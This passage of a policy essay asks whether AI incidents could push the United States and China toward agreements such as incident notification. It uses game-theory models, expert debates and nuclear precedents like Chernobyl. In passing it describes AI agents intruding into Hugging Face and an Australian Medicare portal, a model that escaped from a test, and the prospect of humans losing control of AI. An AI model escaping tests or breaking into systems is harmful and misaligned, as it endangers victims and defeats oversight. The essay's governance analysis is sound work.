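A crisis would affect some of these obstacles more than others. It might make the American government less willing to protect its companies from regulation, because voters would want to know why it had allowed the disaster. It would do much less to make China open its laboratories, and Beijing might become more secretive for fear of revealing a weakness. So a crisis seems more likely to produce agreements that need little inspection, such as a duty to send notifications, than limits on how powerful a model may be. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that states can already coordinate in narrow areas. Six months after their paper appeared, the United States and China agreed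 to set up an incident channel, which is consistent with that view.

### Four factors that decide what a crisis achieves

They have in mind crises much larger than the incidents of 2026. Their examples are AI failures that spread through financial markets and freeze them, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, and a failure that reveals how little control people have over a model. They argue that such a crisis would leave less time for decisions, weaken vetoes and make coordination look like the answer. Whether lasting rules followed would depend on four factors.

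How an incident is framed determines whether people see it as an isolated failure or a threat to many countries. If they see a collective threat, leaders can justify measures that would otherwise seem excessive. By complaining about OpenAI's delay, the Australian prime minister framed the Medicare intrusion as one company's failure. That framing supports tougher demands on OpenAI but gives other governments little reason to negotiate a treaty.

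Legitimate authority matters because a crisis tends to concentrate power temporarily in a few people. A finance minister, a regulator or a group of technical experts can then make decisions that others would normally block. If others reject their right to decide, the response stalls or splits into competing efforts. Such authority will be hard to establish between the United States and China, since neither would accept the other's officials in that role and no international body has comparable standing on AI.

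Crises speed up the use of the legal powers, international forums and emergency procedures that turn decisions into action, but rarely create them. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the nuclear-safety agreements that followed the Chernobyl disaster partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gave governments an established place to negotiate and has no equivalent for AI.

A reform lasts after public fear has faded only if governments and companies both still benefit from it and policy entrepreneurs hold together the coalition that supports it. A rule that one side accepted only in panic would probably not last once complying with it became a serious burden.

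Wilkinson and colleagues drew these factors from expert interviews and case studies of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that comprehensive rules are most likely after an economic or infrastructure crisis that harms all the major powers equally, and that a narrower technical crisis may allow faster coordination among experts. Uneven harm makes it easier to shift blame or claim an advantage. The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions were both narrow, and neither harmed the United States and China equally.

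Three cases cannot show how much each factor matters. The financial crisis had nearly all the favourable conditions and the pandemic lacked most of them, so comparing them does not show what would happen if, say, institutions were ready but the two governments blamed each other. Supporters of the theory could also explain away any disaster that leads to no agreement by saying that one of the factors was missing. Birkland acknowledges a similar problem with focusing events, whose power researchers can judge only by watching what follows. The four factors are therefore more useful as a list of what to check or prepare than as a forecast.

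The paper also claims less than its subtitle, *How a crisis could lead to global coordination*, might suggest. It says that past crises frequently led to "governance of some kind", but concedes that they did not reliably lead to good governance. Whether the resulting rules are effective, fair or durable depends heavily on what institutions and experts prepared beforehand.

### Fear and trust in the assurance game

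The disclosure game from the previous section can show when a shared danger would outweigh a loss of trust. In that game, an incident lowered state A's estimate of the probability that B would disclose. The estimate fell to 0.60, below the threshold of 2/3, so A began to conceal.

Suppose instead that the incident was a disaster that hurt both states, and that both expect a repeat if neither discloses what it knows. The payoff for mutual concealment falls from 2 to 1, and the other payoffs stay the same. If p is the probability that B will disclose, A now expects 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from concealing and still expects 4p from disclosing. Disclosing is therefore better when p is above 1/2. If A estimates p at 0.60, disclosing is worth 2.40 and concealing 2.20, so A discloses even though it trusts B less than it did before the disaster.

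If m is the payoff for mutual concealment, the threshold is m/(1 + m). The table applies this formula to two levels of remaining trust.

| Payoff if both conceal | Threshold | A's choice if p = 0.60 | A's choice if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | Conceal | Conceal |
| 1 | 1/2 | Disclose | Conceal |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | Disclose | Disclose |

An incident can thus change both how much a state fears the danger and how far it trusts its rival. More fear lowers the level of trust a state needs before it will disclose, but the incident may also lower the trust it has, so the outcome depends on which falls more. A disaster that reduced the payoff for mutual concealment to 1 would still end disclosure if it also reduced trust to 0.45. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on international relations, includes both influences among its conditions for cooperation,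 which is more likely when mutual failure to cooperate does more harm and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

The disaster has to frighten both states. If only A suffers, A's threshold falls to 1/2 but B's stays at 2/3. If both estimates are 0.60, A would be willing to disclose but B would not. Once A understood B's position, it would conceal too. This is one reason to expect more cooperation after a crisis that harms all the major powers than after one that harms a single country.

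What each state fears also matters. The calculation assumes that A can reduce the danger by disclosing even if B says nothing in return, perhaps because B would quietly repair the same fault in its own systems. Suppose instead that A fears only what B is hiding. A then loses 1 whenever B conceals, whatever A does, so its payoff for disclosing alone falls from 0 to −1 and its payoff for mutual concealment falls from 2 to 1. The threshold remains 2/3, so A has no more reason to disclose than before, even though it is more afraid. An American government that came to fear Chinese laboratories but not American ones would be in this position.

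### Recklessness, complacency and hasty rules

One objection is that waiting for a crisis is reckless. People would suffer, and nobody can ensure that the first major crisis will be mild enough to learn from. If humans permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, states might have no later chance to negotiate. People who believe that only a crisis can produce agreement may also put less effort into what governments could achieve sooner.

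Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they do not want a crisis and that their approach is "explicitly second-best". They want governments to prepare now, for example by drafting agreements that they could adopt quickly. This answers the charge that they are content to wait, but governments too divided to agree on rules would still have to agree on a draft of them. They respond that a draft commits nobody, so states can settle much of the text and leave enforcement and limits on sovereignty for later. That seems plausible for the wording of a notification, but less so for limits on advanced models, where disagreement over enforcement and sovereignty is the main reason for the deadlock.

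The reply also brings the hopeful argument closer to the pessimistic one. People who expect incidents to deepen rivalry want states to share evidence and plan together, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar work. The two sides disagree mainly about what an incident would do if states had not prepared.

Small incidents might also make governments complacent. If engineers contain each one and nobody dies, officials may conclude that existing precautions work. Birkland defines a focusing event as relatively rare, so a steady run of minor intrusions could stop alarming people. Companies can encourage this complacency by calling each event unforeseeable. DeLeo and colleagues note that such claims let those responsible present a preventable failure as bad luck.

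Yet the same review of research gives a reason to expect small incidents to help, because it reports that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates rather than after a single event. Ten minor intrusions might persuade a government even if one could not. For that to happen, somebody has to record them and show that they have a common cause, as METR began to do with its collection of 44 cases. The experience will not accumulate if companies keep most incidents private, or if each ministry treats its own incidents as isolated faults.

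Rules made in a hurry may also be bad. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not evidence that a government has learned anything, since many laws passed after a disaster give existing institutions more money without any review of whether they work. After an AI crisis, leaders might ban the particular kind of agent that caused it without fixing the underlying fault. Drafting rules in advance would reduce the haste, but the drafters would have to guess what kind of crisis was coming. Wilkinson and colleagues propose agreements made of separate parts, so that governments could choose the ones that fit the crisis. A clause requiring governments to review the rules after a year or two would also help, if enough people were still paying attention.

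Speed can also exclude weaker states. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, institutions dominated by rich countries wrote many of the new rules, and poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence over them. Authority was concentrated, which made a fast response possible but also kept these countries out. Wilkinson and colleagues hope that middle powers can do better in an AI crisis, because some of them can offer neutral places to negotiate, cast deciding votes in international bodies or control parts of the supply chain. Most poor countries have little of this bargaining power.

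An agreement between only the United States and China might still be worthwhile, since they lead in AI and two governments can usually agree on a text faster than two hundred. But it would not necessarily protect other countries. An agreement requiring the United States to notify China would not have required anyone to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

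## The case that joint preparation can achieve little

Both those who expect AI incidents to deepen rivalry and those who hope a crisis will bring agreement want governments to prepare together. Sceptics doubt that rivals can agree on anything that would make much difference. Most of their arguments apply mainly to ambitious agreements, which would limit how fast or how far countries develop AI and let someone check that they comply. The arguments apply less to a modest agreement that would commit each government to tell the other when an AI system from its territory has broken into the other's computers.

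### Relative gains

President Donald Trump opposes cooperating with China on AI because, he says, the United States is ahead. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Anews, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026). On 26 September, just after a summit in Washington with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said he would rather not "integrate" with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

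International-relations scholars call this a concern with relative gains. A state with this concern may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its rival would benefit more. Suppose that sharing safety research would be worth 1 unit to the United States and 3 to China, which has more to learn. If an American president subtracts k units from the value of a deal for every unit by which China's gain exceeds America's, this deal is worth 1 − 2k to him, and he refuses it when k is above 1/2. Suppose also that notifying each other of accidents would be worth 1 unit to the United States and 1.2 to China. That deal is worth 1 − 0.2k to him, so he refuses it only when k is above 5.

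Trump's conduct fits this distinction. On the day he rejected integration, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed on the incident channel.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led American policy on AI and China in President Joe Biden's National Security Council, makes a more detailed argument about relative gains. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists or criminals using dangerous models. He put China eight months behind, close enough to believe it can catch up, so he expects it to reject any limit that would prevent that. He also expects it to use safety talks to seek American technology.

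His main evidence is the only official US–China dialogue on AI risk, held in 2024. He says the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats who complained about American restrictions on chip exports. Rush Doshi, another former Biden official, gave a similar account in May at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* on Trump's visit to Beijing, but thought that more powerful models might make the next attempt different. Both men describe the talks from the American side. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, accepts in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the meeting produced no significant results, but says it identified risks that needed further work. Six months after the meeting, the two presidents reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons.

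VOA reports that McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Doshi, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026) on 25 September, called the AI dialogue "thinner than expected", which suggests he had thought more was possible. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, goes further and suggests that people may remember the summit as a fatal blunder. The outcome cannot settle this disagreement, because it would be the same whether the presidents hardly tried or could go no further. Trump's remarks suggest that he, at least, wasn't trying to get much more.

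McGuire still supports talks. He thinks both countries would benefit from stopping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, he said that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces fear of attack without limiting capabilities. But he wants the United States to combine a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure". He argues that Washington could extend its lead to 18 or 24 months by closing the loopholes in its chip controls, and that China, if it were far behind, would have a reason to negotiate limits on American AI. In the Council's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he likewise called a deal extremely unlikely for now but said that Washington could make one more likely.

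This strategy might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also frighten Chinese leaders into sabotage or a crash programme, as predicted in the case for deepening rivalry. It would also take time, and AI agents may break into foreign systems while Washington waits for its lead to grow. Governments can arrange to warn each other about such accidents without first settling who will win the race.

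### Suspicion of motive

Chinese officials suspect that American proposals to slow AI down are meant to keep China behind. An essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave them an example on 12 September. Amodei called for a global slowdown that would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to stay ahead by continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

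The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", or extracting the abilities of American models to build their own. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would obviously ask what safety cooperation could mean while Washington was restricting its access to computing power.

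Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, adds in *Triumph or Procrastination?*, published by War on the Rocks, that Beijing is optimistic about managing AI's near-term risks. If he is right, an American promise to relax chip controls might remove the suspicion without making China want to slow down.

China does not object to international cooperation as such. In June, its foreign ministry said AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has promoted open-source AI and said no country should develop it as a "solo performance". At a summit in Shenzhen in November, by contrast, Trump said the United States opposed "any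 form of globalist regulation". He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

Washington refuses to share its technology or accept global rules, while Beijing refuses limits that would preserve an American lead. The two governments could agree to report accidents without giving way on these points. Chinese leaders also seem to take the danger seriously for their own reasons. The Los Angeles Times reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Beijing could still suspect that Washington wanted accident reports in order to measure Chinese progress, so it would matter what the reports contained.

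### Verification

Ambitious agreements also need a way to catch cheating. Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads have signatures that other countries can detect, but counting algorithms is much harder, and discovering everything an algorithm can do is harder still. The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, but the same AI model can help with both scientific research and an attack. In the United States, several competing companies build these models, so the government cannot simply open its own facilities to inspectors.

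In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. If two governments banned training agents for cyberattacks, for example, an inspector would need to see what companies were training their models to do. Even then, a company could copy an approved model and retrain it somewhere else.

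McGuire says an agreement with China today would be "impossible to verify". Yet he also argues that with a larger American lead, Beijing would comply for fear that superior American AI would detect cheating. He seems to expect intelligence agencies to verify compliance where agreed inspections cannot. Washington would then judge whether China had complied, and China would have little reason to accept that arrangement.

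Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control all AI. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would enforce standards that others could verify, such as distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. The standards could help inspectors tell military systems from civilian ones, but they would do little about a commercial research model that escaped from a test, as in the Hugging Face case. Sullivan's own answer is to start early, because governments needed years to develop ways of verifying nuclear agreements.

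Notification needs less verification. A victim can compare a report of an intrusion with its own records, but it cannot easily check that the other government has reported every intrusion. Services Australia never noticed the agent in its Medicare portal, so it could not have known if OpenAI had failed to report it. A dishonest government could report only the accidents that its rival was likely to discover anyway. Those reports would still help the rival repair the affected systems, but the rival could not safely treat silence as proof that nothing had happened.

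### Kreps's argument for faster development

If slowing AI down made conflict more likely, governments would be wrong to prepare a joint slowdown, even if they could verify every promise. Sarah Kreps thinks faster development could make relations between great powers more stable. In her chapter for Perry World House and RAND, she reasons that states assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival can do or intends to do. She compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances leaders have to misjudge each other. Her warning about ambiguity before AGI also supports the case that incidents deepen rivalry.

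Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. She imagines governments using it to forecast how a blockade or sanctions might escalate and how a rival would interpret a move. If rivals built separate systems but tested and compared forecasts using shared methods, their expectations might converge.

Her argument holds only if moving faster doesn't raise the yearly risk enough to cancel the benefit of a shorter wait. If the risk of a disastrous misjudgement is 2 per cent in each year before AGI, the total risk over 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Halving the wait to ten years reduces it to about 18 per cent. But if the faster pace doubles the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total over ten years is about 34 per cent, roughly the same as over 20 years at the slower pace.

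Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed does raise the yearly risk because companies and countries cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead. He and Kreps also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage forecast that AI could do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, governments have much less dangerous waiting time to cut.

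Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress. She assumes "moderate" transparency, for example through published test results and information about the computing power developers use. She acknowledges that secret, fragmented development could produce unreliable systems and make matters worse, and that errors could mislead leaders who trusted AGI's forecasts too much. Her remedies include ways to track computing power and shared protocols for responding when AI systems make mistakes, which governments would have to prepare together. Her argument therefore counts against agreements to slow development, but it supports sharing evidence about incidents.

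### Objections to notification

Even a short, honest notification may reveal a weakness, though much less than an agent's full logs would. If Beijing reported that an AI failure had disabled a hospital network, the report might expose a fault that engineers had not yet repaired. Kreps sees a prisoner's dilemma in such openness and thinks authoritarian governments may be especially reluctant to reveal their weaknesses.

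But a notification can be useful without including model weights or training methods. After OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials. A government could pass on a similar request, along with when the intrusion happened, which systems were affected, whether it had stopped, and whom to call. Most of this information is about the victim's systems rather than the sender's model.

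An unknown flaw in widely used software would be harder to report, because the recipient could use the report to attack other computers, including the sender's. The sender could give urgent protective advice first and withhold the technical details until the software's maker fixed the flaw. Governments also have other ways to limit what they disclose. VOA reports that Paul Triolo expects the incident channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

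The message may also never be sent. Bresnick thinks the incident channel is unlikely to be useful because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during crises. This objection applies even to notifications that reveal little, and the record of earlier warning lines is a better test of it than any calculation of interests. Agreeing on a form and a deadline before a crisis might help officials who are slow because they lack authority to speak, but it would not help if their leaders wanted them to stay silent.

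Governments may also have nothing to send through a safety channel. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026), point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Bills to require this have stalled in Congress, and the main federal agency for testing AI has a yearly budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has wide powers over its technology companies but divides their supervision among several ministries and agencies. Each government could fix these problems without the other's consent, so they are more a reason to doubt that the channel will work soon than a reason to think it cannot work.

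### Moral hazard

Joint preparation might also make developers less careful. "Moral hazard" is economists' term for people's tendency to take more risks when they are protected from part of the loss. Suppose a country can test AI agents carefully, with a 5 per cent chance of an incident, or quickly, with a 10 per cent chance. An incident does 100 units of damage, so quick testing adds 5 units of expected damage. The country gains only 4 units from testing quickly, so it tests carefully.

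If a joint plan cuts the damage from an incident to 60, quick testing adds only 3 units of expected damage, so it becomes worthwhile for the country. Total expected damage then rises from 5 to 6. If the plan cuts the damage to 40, the country still tests quickly, but expected damage falls to 4. With these numbers, a plan raises expected damage only if it leaves the damage from an incident between 50 and 80. Above 80, the country does not take the extra risk of testing quickly, and below 50, the reduction in damage more than offsets that risk.

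This calculation treats the country as a single decision-maker, but in the United States companies decide how to test their agents. Even if its government sent a message to another government, a company would still bear its legal costs and the damage to its reputation. If the company had to report every escape so that its government could send the message, it would probably have more reason to be careful.

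Moral hazard is a more serious objection to plans that offer forgiveness. In the earlier disclosure game, an agreement not to impose sanctions over disclosed accidents made openness more attractive. The same agreement could also lead a government to be less strict with its companies, or to report a deliberate attack as an accident. Denying protection when a company had ignored clear warnings could reduce the risk of lax oversight. Denying it to disguised attacks would be harder, because the governments would first have to agree on who had directed the agents.

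### National resilience and alliances

Some sceptics would put the effort into protecting their own country and working with allies instead. The Indian Express editorial *Trump-Xi bonhomie can't paper over tensions* argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has much incentive to constrain AI, and that the history of arms control gives little reason to expect concessions. It urges India to prioritise working with allies and developing its own technical capability. It also warns that a successful US–China dialogue could let the two powers set the rules for everyone else.

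Camp and Bachman (2025) suggest a milder version of this argument in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They note that the US and Chinese governments disagree about the role of the United Nations and about the values that AI rules should reflect. They recommend that Washington work with Britain and Japan if cooperation with China proves impossible, but they present this as a fallback and still propose further talks with Beijing.

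The Medicare intrusion gives this argument some support. Services Australia did not detect the agent, and OpenAI's warning went to an address that staff checked only once a day. Australia could correct both faults without negotiating with anyone. Better defences would also protect the agency from criminals and spies, and would work even if nobody identified who was behind an intrusion. An agreement with the United States, an ally, could have required OpenAI to give earlier notice, but an agreement with China would have made no difference.

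But allies cannot supply the records of a Chinese company whose agent has broken into an American network. Strong defences may limit the damage but still leave officials unsure whether the intrusion was an attack. They may need information from Beijing to find out, even if they treat it with suspicion.

Preparing to exchange notifications need not take much away from national defence. Triolo thinks this would probably need some dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety bodies. The staff would rely on a domestic reporting system, which would also help each government find faults at home. More ambitious agreements would take more of officials' time away from defence. Sullivan says the United States and China negotiated for more than a year to agree on their short statement about AI and nuclear weapons. A treaty limiting AI development would probably take far longer, and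 officials would have to keep revising it as the models changed.

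## Past crises that were followed by agreements

The Chernobyl disaster is the strongest precedent for the view that a crisis makes agreement possible. Five months after the reactor exploded, the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries agreed on two treaties about nuclear accidents. Other crises led to slower or weaker agreements, or changed policy only within individual countries.

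| Crisis | What existed beforehand | Who suffered | How clear the cause was | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet naval incidents, to 1972 | Rules for avoiding collisions at sea | Both navies | Each navy could see the other's ships | Bilateral agreement four years after the first proposal |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | National regulator; international nuclear agency | The United States | Clear after a national inquiry | Domestic reform and an industry body, but no treaty |
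| Chernobyl, 1986 | International agency and voluntary guidelines | The Soviet Union and much of Europe | Origin clear within days; experts revised the explanation until 1992 | Two treaties in five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks and international forums | All major economies | Well understood | New board in 2009, new banking rules in 2010 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The same agency and several treaties | Mainly Japan | Trigger clear at once; lessons took longer | Non-binding plan the same year |
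| WannaCry, 2017 | National cyber agencies; voluntary norms | Organisations in 100 countries | Software flaw clear at once, culprit only later | National reforms, little international change |

People remember most of these crises partly because agreements followed, so the cases are not evidence of how often a crisis leads to agreement. They can still help to identify what made agreement easier or harder.

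### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Radioactive fallout spread as far as Scandinavia and Germany while the Soviet government tried to conceal the accident. On 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormally high radiation. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, recounts that Moscow acknowledged an accident only after Swedish pressure, and even then claimed the situation was under control. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled another 210,000 after 1990.

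Sweden could expose the concealment because its officials could tell from radiation measurements, which anyone with a detector can make, that a reactor somewhere had released radioactive material. An intrusion by an AI agent may leave no public trace, as in the Medicare case, so a government could hope to hide it for much longer than two days.

The Soviet government became more open within weeks of the Chernobyl accident. In early May it invited Hans Blix, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who visited the country with two senior experts, according to the IAEA's annual report for 1986. On 25 August, Soviet specialists began explaining the accident in detail at a meeting in Vienna. IAEA records show that Hungary's delegate later thanked Moscow for the "open and detailed" presentations. Hungary was a Soviet ally, but Fischer's *History of the IAEA* also describes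 the Soviet reports as open.

Their account was still incomplete. The IAEA's safety advisers summarised the meeting in a report that year, but so much new information about the accident emerged that they had to review some of their conclusions. They published a revised report in 1992.

Governments began drafting new rules before they had any of these explanations. Their experts finished both treaties on 15 August, ten days before the Vienna meeting opened. They knew where the fallout had come from and that Moscow had failed to warn its neighbours, which was almost all they needed to know to write a rule about warnings. Rules for running reactors safely took longer, and governments completed the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994. Governments might likewise agree to notify each other of AI incidents while engineers are still arguing about why an agent misbehaved.

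### How governments agreed so quickly

Much of the preparatory work was already done. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's article in the IAEA's bulletin, traces it back to 1959, when the agency first had a plan for arranging help after radioactive accidents. Four Nordic countries signed a mutual-assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and the agency circulated model agreements in 1967. From 1977, some European countries signed bilateral agreements on quick notification and assistance. By 1985, the IAEA had also issued guidelines on which events to report, what information to exchange and how to plan together. But the guidelines were voluntary, so they did not oblige the Soviet Union to warn anyone.

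The IAEA's Board of Governors decided on 21 May to have two treaties drafted. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts in less than four weeks. The agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and came into force on 27 October. Several governments offered to apply the conventions before they took effect, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions* (1986). Watanabe lists the United States, the Soviet Union and China among the states that had signed or ratified the notification convention by August 1987.

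The Option Space argues that agreement would probably have taken years without the IAEA. The Soviet Union might have refused to attend a conference organised by the West, but it already belonged to the IAEA. Among the alternatives, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development excluded the Soviet Union, and the UN General Assembly lacked nuclear expertise. Nobody can test what would have happened without the IAEA, but the Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months even with a fast-track process.

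The experts also saved time by leaving nuclear weapons, the most sensitive subject, out of the binding rules. Many wanted the notification convention to cover weapons, and Iran wanted to include weapons tests. The record of the final session in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) shows that the American expert had orders until the day before to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. The chairman then secured agreement on an article saying that states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The American, British, Chinese and Soviet experts indicated that their governments were prepared to report weapons accidents voluntarily.

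Governments could make a similar agreement on AI that requires reporting of accidents involving commercial agents and makes it optional for military systems. It would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, but it would leave out some of the accidents that a rival would find hardest to distinguish from an attack.

The second treaty, on assistance, lets a state ask any other member for help after a nuclear accident, either directly or through the IAEA. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help. Members tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could make available. The country that asks for help normally directs the work on its own territory.

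Argentina's expert objected that a country giving help could cause damage and leave the recipient to pay for it. A government that sent specialists to stop a foreign AI agent would face the same objection, because shutting down the agent's servers might also shut down a hospital.

### What the notification convention requires

Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to send a notification if an accident releases radioactive material or is likely to. The requirement applies when the release has crossed a border or may do so, and could affect another country's radiological safety. It covers reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport of nuclear material, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry or spacecraft. A government must report accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction as well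 as at its own facilities.

The state must notify the IAEA and every country that may be affected "forthwith". This first message gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. The state must then promptly supply whatever it knows about:

- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount, composition and other characteristics of the release
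- weather and water conditions that could spread it
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures outside the site, whether taken or planned
- how the release will probably change over time

The convention requires a government to report an "assumed" cause and data "as then available", so it can't use an unfinished investigation as a reason to stay silent. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for its delay in notifying Australia. The notifying state must also provide updates and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer questions promptly. Each member must keep a contact point available at all times.

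### What the convention omits

The convention sets no radiation level at which states must report an accident, and no deadline in hours. The state where the accident happened judges whether the release could endanger anyone abroad. Italy's expert objected to this, and Switzerland's expert pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl.

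Italy, Switzerland and Austria proposed that a state should also have to report any accident that led it to take emergency measures for its own population. Neighbouring states can see an evacuation much more easily than they can check a secret fallout forecast. The proposal failed after some experts objected that it exceeded their mandate. Italy reserved its position on the draft, but Italy appears on Watanabe's list a year later.

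For AI, a similar rule might require a government to report any incident that made it order a company to shut down its agents. The rule would miss incidents that companies contained without such an order, but it would give officials a more definite test than "significance".

The convention also allows some secrecy. A state may send information in confidence, which limits how others can use it. France's expert said his government believed states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that could endanger national security. Argentina's expert complained that the drafters had removed an article requiring affected countries to report the contamination they measured. Such reports could have helped countries track the fallout and would have let them compare the Soviet account with their own evidence.

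The convention does not provide for an independent investigation or penalize a state that fails to report an accident. A country can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of either procedure when it joins. The convention therefore relies on governments wanting to protect their reputations or expecting others to discover the accident anyway.

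The convention also lacks joint planning. Iran's expert argued that notification would work only if governments had made plans in advance, and he wanted the convention to mention such plans among the further agreements states might make. The American expert opposed this, and Iran withdrew the proposal. Sweden's expert expected neighbouring countries to fill the gap with their own agreements, which could include precise triggers, emergency planning and joint training.

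Some states later accepted a voluntary arrangement with a numerical threshold and a deadline for reporting, neither of which the binding convention had. In 1990, the IAEA began trials of the International Nuclear Event Scale, which ranks events from 1, the most minor, to 7. By the end of that year, according to Fischer, 25 states had agreed to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours. By mid-1997, 59 states used the scale.

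### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Seven years before Chernobyl, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania alarmed the public but did not lead to a treaty. On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault, mechanical failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown. The plant released a negligible amount of radiation, but around 140,000 people left the area. President Jimmy Carter set up a commission chaired by John Kemeny, and its report prompted the American nuclear regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning.

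In December 1979, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants and lets companies compare their safety performance, so managers face pressure from their peers as well as from the government.

France and the Netherlands sent observers, and several governments changed their own training and emergency plans. According to The Option Space, no treaty followed because the accident did no harm abroad and revealed faults that the United States could correct alone. Chernobyl did cause harm abroad, but it was also a far worse accident, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of cross-border harm from that of scale.

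Three Mile Island helped governments and companies respond to Chernobyl. In 1982 the IAEA began sending teams to review safety at nuclear plants, at the host country's invitation. After Chernobyl, plant managers created the World Association of Nuclear Operators, partly on the model of the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and held its first meeting in Moscow in 1989. The share of the IAEA's technical assistance that went to safety also rose, from about 8 per cent just after Three Mile Island to more than a quarter in later years. AI companies could set up a similar body after an incident even if their governments could not agree on a treaty.

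The accident at Fukushima in Japan was much more serious than Three Mile Island, but it did not lead to a new treaty either. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Experts rated the accident at 7 on the international scale for nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France pressed for deep reforms of the international safety system and promised a special G20 meeting, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*. Governments adopted only a non-binding action plan.

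A high rating was therefore not enough to produce another binding agreement. One likely reason is that governments already had treaties on notification, assistance and reactor safety, so Fukushima exposed no gap as obvious as the earlier lack of a duty to warn neighbours. Another is that Japan suffered most of the harm. John Ahearne, a former head of the American nuclear regulator, also pointed out that after both earlier accidents, experts had needed several years to work out what could have prevented them. Supporters of stricter safety rules would have had to keep political leaders interested for that long.

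### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships and aircraft shadowed and harassed each other, and sometimes collided. In March 1968 the United States proposed talks on preventing such incidents from becoming more serious. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that after incidents involving destroyers in 1970 and 1971, "it was obvious something had to be done".

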